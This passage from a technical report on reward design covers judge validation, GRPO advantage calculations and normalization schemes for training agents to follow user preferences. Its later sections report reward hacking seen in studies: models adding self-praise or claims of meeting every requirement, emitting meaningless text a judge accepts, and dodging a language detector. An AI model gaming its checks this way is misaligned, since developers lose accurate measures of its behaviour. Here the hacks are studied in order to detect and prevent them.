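To check the judge, two people each labelled 50 different sessions. The judge agreed with them on 95.7% of the task criteria, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judge also counted the agent's unnecessary requests for information, and agreement on those counts was 93.9%, with a kappa of 0.82. Gemini 3.7 Flash then re-judged every session from the main experiment and agreed with Claude on 95.9% of the criteria.

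This is much better evidence than UserVille's, and it includes the fixed-session comparison that the simulator swap lacks. But only one person labelled each session, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed, and the agreement figures combine false passes with false fails. The criteria are also fairly concrete, such as whether the agent booked a table for the right number of people, so a judge of "detailed" questions may do worse.

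### Several verdicts in one session

Error rates per question can look acceptable and still produce unreliable rewards for whole sessions. UserVille adds a bonus of 0.05 when the agent fully complies with the preference, so one false fail is enough to lose it. If the judge wrongly fails 10% of compliant questions and its errors are independent, an agent that asks n compliant questions keeps the bonus with probability 0.9ⁿ:

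| Compliant questions | Keeps the bonus | Loses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |

An agent that follows a user's preference for one question at a time may need five turns, and would then lose the bonus in 41% of its sessions despite complying. Keeping that figure below 5% would require a judge that wrongly fails at most about 1% of compliant questions.

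Assuming that the judge's errors are independent gives a pessimistic estimate of the loss. If a particular phrasing triggers the errors, the judge may fail all five questions in one session and none in the next, which would bring the loss closer to 10%. Because errors can cluster in this way, a developer can't reliably calculate session-level error rates from question-level ones and should measure both.

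Longer sessions also make false passes rarer. If one of a session's five questions breaks the preference, the agent gets the bonus only when the judge misses that violation and passes the other four questions. For a judge that catches 85% of violations and passes 90% of compliant questions, the probability is 0.15 × 0.9⁴, or about 10%.

### A validation procedure

The developer should freeze the judge and save the labelled sessions, because the measured error rates apply only to a particular combination of model version, prompt, criterion and evidence. If any of these changes, the developer can run the new judge on the same sessions and compare the error rates.

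**2. Each preference needs its own sample.** An average across preferences can hide one that the judge checks poorly. If a judge catches 98% of violations for each of 13 preferences but only half for "includes a joke", its average is still almost 95%. Each sample also needs enough violations, which are rare when the agent behaves well. A random sample of 100 sessions from an agent with 90% adherence contains only about ten violations. The developer can add sessions from the untrained agent, but should report them separately in case their violations are easier to spot.

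A sample with equal numbers of sessions that the judge passed and failed gives the wrong sensitivity and specificity unless it is reweighted, because those rates are calculated separately over the truly compliant and the truly violating sessions.

**3. Two people should label every item.** They should work independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, and label against the user's stated preference instead of the judge's criterion. If they used the judge's criterion, a judge that enforces UserVille's one-sentence limit would count as correct, although the user only asked for short questions. If the two people often disagree, the developer should clarify the preference before measuring any judge. In RuVerBench, annotators flagged items that the evidence couldn't settle instead of guessing.

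**4. An evaluation of the judge should report both error rates with their counts.** For example, "passed 90 of 100 compliant questions and failed 85 of 100 violating ones" gives all the numbers needed for the correction. High agreement between judges, as in PrefIx, does not replace this comparison with human judgments.

**5. Choose the sample size from the precision required.** The corrected score inherits the uncertainty in both error rates. With n judged sessions, m₁ labelled compliant ones and m₀ labelled violating ones, Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

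[observed(1 − observed)/n + (1 − p)² · spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + p² · sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J².

Running the judge on more sessions shrinks only the first term. In the example with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, 100 labels of each type leave a 95% margin of error of about 7.6 points when true adherence is 20% and 7.1 points when it is 90%, no matter how many sessions the judge scores. For a margin of 5 points, the developer needs roughly 200 to 235 labels of each type.

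At 20% adherence, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-pass rate, so giving 165 of the 200 labels to violating sessions reduces the margin to 6.4 points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each type and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. Their example, in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, is unusually favourable because the corrected score is zero, which removes the lower half of the interval.

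Two people would label 2,800 questions if each of UserVille's 14 judged preferences had 100 compliant and 100 violating questions. Code can label the questions about capitals, commas and JSON, which leaves 2,200 for people. RuVerBench's annotation took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item, but these questions should take less time because each is far shorter than a coding session. A developer with less time could start with the vaguest criteria.

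**6. The judge's error rates should be measured again after training.** Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that applying a judge's error rates on one model's answers to another model can mislead developers. Mistral Large judged two models' answers to the same biology questions. Its J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3, which is close to guessing. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

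Training also turns an agent into a different model, so the judge's error rates may change. Suppose the agent's true adherence stays at 70%, but its remaining violations become harder to spot, and the judge's specificity drops from 85% to 60%. The observed score rises from 67.5% to 75%. Correcting the second score with the old rates gives 80%, so the correction increases the apparent gain from 7.5 points to 10, even though the agent hasn't improved. New labels from the trained agent's sessions would reveal the drop in specificity, and correcting with the updated rate would again give 70%.

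## Turning verdicts into a training reward

Training can only use a verdict once it is a number that can be compared across sessions. In PPP, Sun and colleagues give each session a total reward that is a plain sum of three terms:

R = R_task + R_effort + R_adherence.

The three terms are called productivity, proactivity and personalization. Productivity, the task term, lies between 0 and 1. The other two each have a small bonus for a clean session and penalties that add up.

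| Term | Bonus | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | +0.05 if every question was low-effort | 0.1 per medium-effort question, 0.5 per high-effort question |
| Adherence | +0.05 if the agent fully complied | Depends on the preference |

The adherence penalties are as follows:

| Penalty | Preferences |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per violating question | Very short questions; detailed questions; simple questions; try first |
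| 0.5 per violating question | Multiple choice; one question at a time; all eight held-out preferences |
| 1 per session | No questions; only at the beginning; all in one turn |
| 1 per missing ask turn, up to 3 | At least three questions |
| None | No specific preference; can answer expert questions |

The held-out preferences never occur in training, so the agent can incur the 0.5 penalty with only two kinds of user while it learns. The penalties are large compared with the bonuses. Asking the multiple-choice user an open question lowers the reward by 0.55 relative to asking a compliant one, and asking a single question of the user who wants none lowers it by 1.05, which is more than a perfect task score.

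### Four sessions with the multiple-choice user

Suppose an agent attempts the same software task four times for a user who answers only multiple-choice questions. Suppose also that every question is low-effort, which isolates the adherence penalty.

| Session | Task | Questions | Effort | Adherence | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | One, with options | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.8 | One, open | +0.05 | −0.50 | 0.35 |
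| C | 0.5 | None | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.9 | Three, open | +0.05 | −1.50 | −0.55 |

The total for C includes both bonuses, on the assumption that a session without questions earns them. The totals for B and D are slightly too high, because this user's refusals would make the open questions medium-effort, which would lower B to 0.20 and D to −0.90.

### Comparing each session with its group

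PPP uses a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same prompt. Training reinforces sessions whose relative score, called the advantage, is positive and discourages those with a negative one. Sun and colleagues print this formula for the advantage:

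Âᵢ = [clip(Rᵢ, 0, 1) − mean(R₁, …, R_G)] / std(R₁, …, R_G).

G is the number of sessions in the group, which is eight in PPP and four in the example. The clip function replaces any reward below 0 with 0 and any reward above 1 with 1.

The printed formula clips the session's own reward but computes the mean and standard deviation from the raw rewards. The standard version, which *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies to summed rewards, uses the same rewards for the session's score, the mean and the standard deviation. A programmer would probably clip every reward first and use the clipped values throughout. For the four sessions, clipping raises the mean from 0.325 to 0.4625 and lowers the standard deviation from 0.541 to 0.330.

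| Session | R | As printed | Clipped throughout | Never clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.34 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| D | −0.55 | −0.60 | −1.40 | −1.62 |

This detail determines whether training discourages B. With raw rewards, D pulls the group's mean down to just below B's score, so training slightly reinforces B, even though it asks an open question of a user who had ruled out open questions. With clipped rewards, D counts as 0, so the mean stays above B's score and B's advantage is negative.

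Under the printed formula, a worse session can even get a positive advantage. If D had contained six open questions instead of three, its reward would be −2.05 and the group's mean would be −0.05. D's clipped reward of 0 would then be above the mean, giving it a positive advantage (0.04). In a group of eight, a single bad session would need an even lower reward to have this effect, though several could produce it together. The effect is presumably unintended, so the formula may just be a loose description of code that clips first. A developer who reuses the published code should check whether it does.

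Clipping throughout fixes the problem but hides how badly D failed. With two open questions instead of three, D's reward would rise from −0.55 to −0.05, but clipping sets both to 0, so training gives the agent no credit for the improvement. The upper limit also hides differences, since a perfect task score with both bonuses comes to 1.10 and is clipped to 1. The research task has one correct answer, so if its task term is 0 or 1, a correct session earns the same reward with or without the bonuses.

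Training applies the session's advantage to every token the model wrote and skips the tokens that came from tools or the user. For each token it computes r, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced the session, and maximizes

min(r · Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â).

This clip removes the incentive to change a token's probability much further in one update, and is unrelated to reward clipping. Because all the tokens share one advantage, the careful code reading in D gets the same negative advantage as the three open questions. *UserRL* tried other ways to distribute the reward within a session. Project Lifelong Agents lists these as an even spread over the turns, the last turn only, and weights based on the user's feedback.

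### When the size of a penalty makes no difference

Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of the coefficients. Suppose three of four sessions have a reward of 0.90, and the fourth has the same task score but violates the preference once. Its reward is 0.75 with a penalty of 0.1 and 0.35 with a penalty of 0.5. In both cases, the advantages are 0.58 for each compliant session and −1.73 for the violating one, because the larger penalty also increases the standard deviation. The size of the penalty matters only when the sessions also differ in something else, such as task success. To judge whether 0.5 is too harsh, a developer therefore has to look at how much task scores vary within a group.

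One proposed remedy is to leave out the division. According to the textbook, this gives less weight to prompts on which nearly every attempt fails and a few succeed, though these may be valuable to learn from. Liu and colleagues tried it on a small model that was learning to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required output format. Correctness improved, but 0% of the model's test outputs had the right format, compared with 76% when the division was kept.

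Clipping can also flatten a graded penalty. For the user who wants at least three questions, a session with zero, one or two ask turns gets a penalty of 3, 2 or 1. Since the task term is at most 1, the clipped reward is 0 for zero or one ask turn and at most 0.05 for two. A third ask turn can raise it to 1. An agent that usually asks nothing would have to reach three ask turns by chance before training could reinforce asking more.

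### Silence as compliance

An agent that asks no questions incurs none of the per-question penalties. If it still earns the bonus, its adherence term is at the maximum of 0.05, and asking a question can only leave the term unchanged or lower it.

An agent that hasn't yet learned the format has the most to lose. If half of its questions to the multiple-choice user are open, one question changes the expected adherence term to

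0.5 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.225,

compared with 0.05 for silence. The answer to the question has to raise the task score by more than 0.275 to make up for that. Judging errors keep some of this cost in place even after the agent has learned. With a judge that wrongly fails 10% of compliant questions, an agent that always offers options expects 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.005 from one question, which is still 0.055 less than silence earns.

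What Sun and colleagues leave unclear is whether silence does earn the bonuses. The effort bonus goes to sessions in which all questions were low-effort, a condition that a session with no questions meets only in the logician's sense. UserVille also classes silent failures on vague prompts as high-effort, but the reward imposes its 0.5 penalty for each high-effort *question*, and a silent session has none. Depending on the code, session C could therefore earn any of these totals:

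- 0.60 with both bonuses;
- 0.50 with neither;
- 0.05 with the adherence bonus and the high-effort penalty;
- 0.00 with the high-effort penalty and no bonus.

B earns 0.35, so silence scores higher than a badly asked question under the first two readings and lower under the last two. The last two also require someone to decide whether a half-right list of functions, like the one in C, counts as wrong.

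Sun and colleagues explain that the effort term's 0.05 bonus is there "to encourage necessary clarification questions", which it can do only if the agent has to ask something to get it. That suggests an agent that asks nothing doesn't earn the effort bonus, though it doesn't settle whether that agent earns the adherence bonus. The task reward also encourages asking whenever the missing information matters.

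This pressure is wrong for a user who wants no questions. Suppose the agent can solve a research task only by asking. If it stays silent and fails, it gets 0.10, assuming silence earns both bonuses. If it asks one easy question and succeeds, it gets 1 + 0.05 − 1 = 0.05, so following the user's preference scores slightly higher. Under the reading that penalizes silent failures, the silent session drops to −0.45, which is clipped to 0, and asking scores higher. A developer could avoid this by switching off the penalty for silent failure whenever the user has asked not to be questioned.

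### What the coefficient test varied

Sun and colleagues report a preliminary experiment in support of their coefficients. The last column below is the difference between the other two.

| Training reward | Questions per session | Good questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 2.26 |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

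The penalties removed 70% of the good questions along with about 96% of the others. Adding the effort bonus brought back roughly 0.3 good questions per session without increasing the others. This is consistent with silence not earning the bonus, since a bonus the agent could get by staying silent would probably not have made it ask more.

The experiment varied the effort terms but not the adherence penalties, so it doesn't show whether the penalty should be 0.1 for a long question and 0.5 for an open one, or 1 for breaking a session-wide rule. A developer could test those choices by training one agent with the published adherence penalties and another with the same penalty for every preference, then comparing task success, adherence and the number of questions for each type of user. The difference might be small because of how GRPO rescales rewards.

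### A score that leaves out silent sessions

The coefficients apply only in training. The evaluation score leaves out sessions without a question, so for the user who wants no questions it can only be 0% or undefined:

| Agent | Sessions with a question, out of 100 | True adherence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 100% | undefined (0/0) |
| Rarely asks | 10 | 90% | 0% |
| Always asks | 100 | 0% | 0% |

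The training reward handles this user correctly because it penalizes questions and neither rewards nor penalizes silence. An agent could therefore learn the preference perfectly, and the only effect on its evaluation score would be a missing value. The opposite error occurs with the user who wants at least three questions, because a silent session violates that preference but the average excludes the session.

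This also affects comparisons before and after training. On vague software tasks, Sun and colleagues report that training raised the share of sessions with a question from 50% to 100% and adherence from 69.07 to 89.26. If both figures cover the same mix of users, the adherence score before training covers only half of the agent's sessions, while the score after training covers all of them. Counting every session without a question as compliant would raise the untrained agent's score to about 84.5, leaving a gain of less than 5 points. Counting them all as violations would lower it to about 34.5, for a gain of nearly 55. The published gain of 20 points lies between the two, but neither way of counting is right for all 20 users.

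If the share were exactly 100%, the agent would also have questioned the user who had asked it not to. The figure may be rounded or come from a subset of users. Sun and colleagues did use only the preference for detailed questions in a related comparison of vague and precise prompts.

Reporting three shares for each preference would be clearer: sessions where the agent asked and complied, those where it asked and violated the preference, and those where it asked nothing. The developer can then count the sessions without questions as passes, failures or neither, depending on the preference.

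### Normalizing task and preference rewards separately

Methods commonly add the reward terms together before comparing sessions. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), an overview of reward designs, notes that such methods all have to keep any one term from dominating the training signal.

Liu and colleagues show that adding rewards before normalizing them can also lose information. For example, two attempts at one task might be scored with two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one attempt earns neither reward and the other earns one, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). If the other attempt earns both, the advantages are the same. Their alternative, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group before adding the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. GDPO then rescales the sums across the whole training batch.

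Applied to the four sessions with the multiple-choice user, before the batch step, the method gives:

| Session | Task, normalized | Adherence, normalized | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.16 |
| B | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.29 |
| C | −1.67 | 0.83 | −0.84 |
| D | 1.00 | −1.62 | −0.62 |

The effort term is the same in all four sessions, so it drops out. Silence now has a clearly negative advantage because C's low task score counts as much as its good adherence. B's advantage is positive again because one violation is about average when D has three. If the adherence reward is either 1 or 0, B falls to −0.67, while D rises to 0 because its high task score exactly offsets its failure on adherence. Doubling the weight of this pass-or-fail reward discourages both, lowering B to −1.67 and D to −1.00, and makes C slightly positive. Separate normalization makes the weights more meaningful,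 but the developer still has to choose them.

In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, GDPO achieved 80.7% correct formatting and 32.8% average accuracy, compared with 76.3% and 30.2% for GRPO, averaged over five runs. They also found that adjusting reward weights alone often fails when one reward is much easier to earn. Models trained on mathematics quickly learned to keep their answers short, and cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often they exceeded the length limit.

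It worked better to give the easy reward, the one for length, only for correct answers. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on a set of hard competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Similarly, a developer could give PPP's adherence bonus only when the agent solves the task, so that a silent failure gets nothing extra. The penalties should stay unconditional, since the user's preference still applies when the agent fails.

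Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, combine separate normalization with a memory of each user's past scores. Their method, PARPO, treats the task reward as GRPO does. For the preference reward, it keeps a running mean m and a running variance v for each user, and computes

baseline = max(group mean, m − γ√v),

A_pers = (R_pers − baseline) / (√v + ε).

The total advantage is a weighted sum of the task and preference advantages. γ sets how far below the user's usual score the baseline may fall, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

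The memory helps when every attempt in a group makes the same mistake. Suppose all eight sessions with the multiple-choice user contain one open question, so that each has an adherence term of −0.5. Because the terms are equal, GRPO gives no signal about adherence. If that user's past sessions have averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and γ is 1, PARPO's baseline is −0.2 and every session gets a preference advantage of −1.5. Early in training, when the agent has always asked open questions, the history is as bad as the group and this advantage disappears. Zhang and colleagues describe the memory as keeping the baseline from drifting too far above the user's history, but taking a maximum instead keeps it from falling too far below that history.

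They tested PARPO on ETAPP, a benchmark for personal-assistant agents, where a language model scores the results:

| Training method | Overall score | Personalization (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| PARPO | 0.771 | 4.23 |
| Separate normalization without the memory | 0.725 | 3.90 |
| GRPO on the combined reward | 0.723 | 3.93 |
| No preference reward | 0.721 | 3.75 |

Separate normalization alone gained almost nothing over GRPO, and nearly all of PARPO's advantage came from the memory. It is unclear how much of this would carry over to UserVille. The preferences in ETAPP come from user profiles and concern things like planning and tool use, and a learned network supplies part of the preference reward. In UserVille, the same 12 preferences recur throughout training, so a developer could keep one running mean and variance for each.

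### Pooling the scale across similar users

*PB-GRPO*, from researchers at Amazon and the University of Wisconsin, changes only the denominator of the GRPO formula. The reward of each session still has its own prompt's mean subtracted, so an easy task doesn't make an agent look good. The standard deviation, however, comes from all the sessions with users who share a preference:

σₖ = √[ Σ (R_q,i − μ_q)² / n ],

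where μ_q is the mean for prompt q, and the sum runs over all n sessions in preference group k. With only eight sessions, an estimate of the spread is noisy. If PPP's batch size of 64 counts tasks, about five tasks per batch share each of its 13 settings, which gives roughly 40 sessions for the estimate.

Pooling also makes the size of a penalty matter more within one preference. In the earlier example, with three rewards of 0.90 and one of 0.75, GRPO gives the violating session an advantage of −1.73. If the pooled standard deviation for that preference is 0.3, the advantage is only −0.38, and it would be −1.38 if the session's reward were 0.35 instead of 0.75. The difference between a penalty of 0.1 for one preference and 0.5 for another may still largely disappear, because each preference has its own pooled standard deviation.

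In the Amazon team's experiment, agents trained with this method satisfied 63.8% of users on a held-out set of 100 invented people, compared with 54.6% for GRPO and 38.5% for a method that uses one scale for the whole batch. The users hid their preferences. The same language model played the users and judged the dialogues, and the team did not check its judgments against human ratings. The experiment compared one training run per method, so part of the nine-point gain over GRPO could be chance.

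### A fixed mix of rubric and rule

PARPO and PB-GRPO both start from a finished preference reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, combines a judge and a rule in one reward. The team trains a model to predict how software will respond to an agent's actions, such as what a terminal will print after a command. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, and the average is multiplied by 5 to give a score between 5 and 25. Some training items also come with code that checks the prediction and returns 0 or 25. The team mixes the two scores at a ratio of 9 to 1.

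The team included the rule as an anchor because the model had learned to raise the judge's score by adding self-praising phrases. They also tried two simpler rewards. In the first, a judge chose whether the new prediction or an earlier model's was closer to the real output. Training was slow because the judge's choice was unstable when both were plausible. In the second, a judge decided whether a prediction could pass for real output, and training barely progressed. Training was stable with the five-part rubric and the rule, which is some evidence for using graded scores when quality varies by degree.

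A rule check with a tenth of the weight can't do much to correct the judge, though. If the weights apply to the same item, passing the rule is worth 2.5 of the 25 points, and a judge's score that is 2.8 points too high makes up for failing it. Code can check a preference like "no commas" exactly, yet a message full of commas could still earn 22.5 points.

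## What agents learn from these rewards and how they exploit errors

### What PPP training changed

Sun and colleagues trained their agent for 200 steps and tested it on 488 software tasks and 100 research tasks, all with vague prompts. They averaged the scores over the 20 simulated users. They then repeated the training with parts of the reward removed. In the table, "effort" is the percentage of sessions that required little effort from the user.

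| Training reward | Software: task | Effort | Adherence | Research: task | Effort | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 | 18.20 | 37.60 | 64.76 |
| Task, effort and adherence (PPP) | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 | 26.63 | 47.69 | 76.85 |
| Task and adherence | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 | 23.00 | 44.79 | 77.18 |
| Task and effort | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 | 26.60 | 47.42 | 55.48 |
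| Task only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 | 25.45 | 39.60 | 48.21 |

Training with the full reward raised adherence by 20 points on software and 12 on research. Training without the adherence term lowered adherence well below the untrained model's level on both. Task success was almost the same with and without the term, so following preferences barely reduced it. On software, there was a trade-off between adherence and effort, since removing the reward term for either one raised the score for the other.

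Results on the eight held-out preferences were similar. With the full reward, average adherence to them improved over training. Without the adherence term, it improved at first but declined after about 100 steps, and adherence to the JSON preference fell from about 1.00 to 0.30. Nothing in that run rewarded JSON, so the model could already write it on request but stopped doing so. For formats like JSON, the adherence reward may mostly preserve an ability that task training would otherwise weaken. No user in training asked for JSON, so the benefit must have come from rewarding adherence to other preferences.

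Published summaries give PPP's average gain as either 21.6 or 16.7 points. Both figures average the six scores in the table, but the first compares PPP (62.04) with GPT-5 (40.40) and the second compares it with the untrained model (45.32). The paper's abstract describes the 16.7 points as a gain over "strong LLM baselines (including GPT-5)", which doesn't match its table. The gap in adherence on software, where GPT-5 scored only 12.96, alone contributes 12.7 of the 21.6 points.

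Some of what the agent learned carried over to full bug fixing, which it hadn't practised. On 100 tasks with vague prompts, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%, and it asked 1.8 questions per session instead of 0.1. With precise prompts, its success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%.

These results can't show how much of the gain in adherence is real, because GPT-5-Nano applied the same one-sentence criteria in training and in the final test. An agent that had learned to satisfy the judge would score as well as one that had learned to satisfy the user. If true adherence on software had stayed at 65% and the judge had always passed 95% of compliant sessions, its false-pass rate would have had to rise from 21% to 79% to produce the published gain. So large a rise is unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the gain. Adherence stayed above 83% with every model in the simulator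 swap, which is somewhat reassuring, but all five models used the same criteria. The scores also leave out sessions without questions, so each row of the table covers a different set of sessions.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Researchers call any automatic check of a model's output, whether a rule or a judge, a verifier. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses what happens when a verifier makes random errors during GRPO training. The strength of the training signal depends on Youden's J, which measures how well the verdicts separate compliant sessions from violating ones. The average advantage of a compliant session exceeds that of a violating one by

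gap = J / √(observed · (1 − observed)),

where "observed" is the share of sessions that pass. Take the earlier example of a judge with 90% sensitivity, 85% specificity and a J of 0.75. If half the sessions comply, the gap is 1.50, compared with 2.00 for a perfect judge. If 90% comply, it is 1.97, compared with 3.33. The judge's errors therefore remove a quarter of the signal when the agent is mediocre and about 40% when it is good. Training still moves in the right direction as long as J is positive. At zero the agent learns nothing from the verdicts, and below zero it learns the opposite of what the developer wanted.

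The analysis assumes the reward is 0 or 1 and an error depends only on whether the session complied. PPP's reward has several terms, so the formula describes only its adherence term.

In experiments on coding tasks, training tolerated a lot of random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best test score during training was 0.892 with 5% false passes and 5% false fails, 0.869 with 30% of each, and 0.851 with 40% of each. It dropped to 0.781 with 50% of each, where J is zero. Nearly all these results come from a single random seed. According to the paper, they also don't establish whether false passes or false fails are worse in general.

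### Errors tied to a behaviour teach that behaviour

A real judge's errors often depend on what the agent does, such as how long its questions are.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error by training two small models on arithmetic problems and deliberately adding errors to an otherwise exact check. With an accurate check, the models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. Moderate random errors and most false fails only slowed this improvement. False passes tied to a behaviour did lasting damage, how much depending on the behaviour. When the check passed any answer containing a certain polite opening word, the model added the word, kept reasoning mostly correctly, and stopped improving early. When the trigger was the name of a programming language, the model began to write code and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi give the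 final accuracies as 64.3% for the polite word and 0.6% for the programming language, compared with 85.6% for the accurate check.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

C(t) = the average true advantage of the outputs that contain t.

The true advantage is what GRPO would compute from an accurate check. If C(t) is positive, outputs with the trigger are better than average, so rewarding the trigger moves the model partly in the right direction until every output passes and learning stops. If C(t) is negative and the trigger is common at the start, training reinforces bad outputs and performance collapses. Rare triggers with a negative C(t) tend to disappear because the correct part of the reward discourages them.

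The same calculation works for preferences. Suppose four of eight sessions truly follow a preference, so the true advantages are +1 and −1.

- The user wants detailed questions, and the judge passes every long one. If five sessions contain long questions, three of them detailed and two padded, C = (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. The agent would probably learn to write long questions and then stop improving.
- The user wants the agent to try first, and the judge passes any question that claims prior effort. If five sessions make the claim and only one of them is truthful, C = (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. Training would reinforce false claims.

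Egashira and colleagues also found that a smaller error can do more harm. Their check first accepted wrong answers close to the right one on either side. When they halved this range so that the check accepted wrong answers on only one side, fewer passed at the start, but the final results were worse, probably because training now pushed the answers in one direction.

Models can learn strange habits even from false fails. In one test, the check rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. One of the two models learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repeated English words that confused the detector. A developer who uses a language detector for UserVille's Italian speaker should expect similar behaviour.

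Some systematic errors do not grow during training, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined software tests that accepted some incorrect programs because of natural weaknesses, not planted errors. In three families of models, the share of false passes stayed level or declined slightly. Still, close to half of the wrongly awarded reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that an analysis of the tests could have identified in advance. A developer should therefore look for false passes separately for each preference, because an average can hide errors concentrated in a few of them.

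In Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the mathematics shows how reward can rise while true performance falls. Let a be the share of outputs that pass and h the share of those passes that are false. Truly correct outputs then make up a(1 − h) of the total. If a rises from 60% to 90% while h rises from 10% to 50%, the reward improves by half but correct outputs fall from 54% to 45%. At any moment, correctness is falling if

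a · (rate of change of h) > (1 − h) · (rate of change of a).

They also prove that the training record can't reveal this in general. Two worlds can have the same agent and the same check, yet every passing session follows the preference in one and some don't in the other. Because the check gives the same verdicts in both, training produces the same sessions, rewards and updates, and no analysis of these alone can distinguish the worlds. Someone who reads the sessions and judges them independently can, because their judgement is new information. The theory assumes a fixed check that never rejects a correct output, and it replaces the training steps with a smooth idealized process.

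### Rules and judges in mathematics

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rules and language-model judges as rewards for solving mathematics problems. The study first tested both on 8,000 fixed answers labelled by GPT-4o, whose labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample (a kappa of 0.93). More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules recognised only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. They also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers can take complicated forms.

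The natural remedy is to have a judge review whatever the rule rejects. With a small off-the-shelf judge doing this, the trained model averaged 57.3% on standard mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% for the rule alone, but training took about 26% longer.

Huang and colleagues then trained the same judge to verify answers better. Among answers that the rule had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it passed were correct, up from 68%. However, the improved judge did worse as a reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward suddenly climbed while GPT-4o's scores for the same model's answers fell steeply, because the model had learned to produce meaningless text that the judge accepted. The model's best test average was 55.6%, barely above the result with the rule alone.

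A further test covered 13 kinds of misleading answer, such as empty or irrelevant text. Some of them fooled off-the-shelf judges too, in one case 78% of the time. The judge that had worked well in training was among those fooled, so the model may not have found the judge's weaknesses. The most robust judges were trained to output a verdict without first writing out their reasoning. One of them served as the reward in another training run, and its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Pan and colleagues, however, found that judges were more accurate when they gave reasons. The two findings come from different judges and tasks, so a developer designing a rubric would have to test both formats.

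The lesson that applies best to preferences is that a judge's accuracy on saved sessions doesn't show how reliable it will be during training. The weakness of the rules applies less well, because a rule that counts calls to the question tool doesn't have to recognize many equivalent forms, as a rule that checks mathematical answers does. It will reject more sessions as agents improve only if better agents start to ask in ways the rule's author didn't foresee.

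The exploits would probably differ as well. In the mathematics experiments, the answer only had to pass the check, but a question to a simulated user also has to obtain useful information. Meaningless text would therefore lower task success and probably incur an effort penalty. An agent in UserVille has more to gain from exploits that leave the question usable, such as padding it or adding perfunctory answer options.

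### Agents that declare their own success

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, studied a problem closer to preferences. Their benchmark has 1,645 conversations in which people wrote both the instructions and the criteria for following them. For training, they built a judge from Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, and compared its verdicts with human ones on conversations it hadn't seen:

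| Judge | Agreement with people (F1) |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained | 0.515 |
| After supervised training on human verdicts | 0.656 |
| After further reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model | 0.723 |

In early experiments by He and colleagues, the model under training learned to add sentences declaring that its response met every requirement, and the judge gave it credit for them. They responded by adding two criteria to every rubric, that the response be free of odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations and that it not be cut off at the end. They report that these criteria solved the problem, and that it returned when they removed them. Their evidence is a qualitative comparison with examples, and they give no count of how often the behaviour occurred. The model that Qwen-AgentWorld's developers trained picked up a similar habit of praising itself.

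Training raised the model's score on the benchmark from 51.4 to 58.1, with o3-mini as the judge. This is better evidence than PPP's because a different model did the final scoring. On IFEval, which is scored by code, the score rose only from 89.9 to 90.0, though there was little room for improvement.

The same study tested ways to combine verdicts on individual criteria into one reward. Giving a reward of 1 only when a response met all its criteria led to a score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for rewarding the share of criteria met. He et al. suggest that errors on individual criteria add noise to the fractional reward. But the benchmark also counts only complete success, which favours the stricter reward. The paper reports an average of 55.7 for an equal mix of the two rewards, but the mix's three category scores average 52.8. The result is a reason to test partial credit for a preference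 before relying on it.

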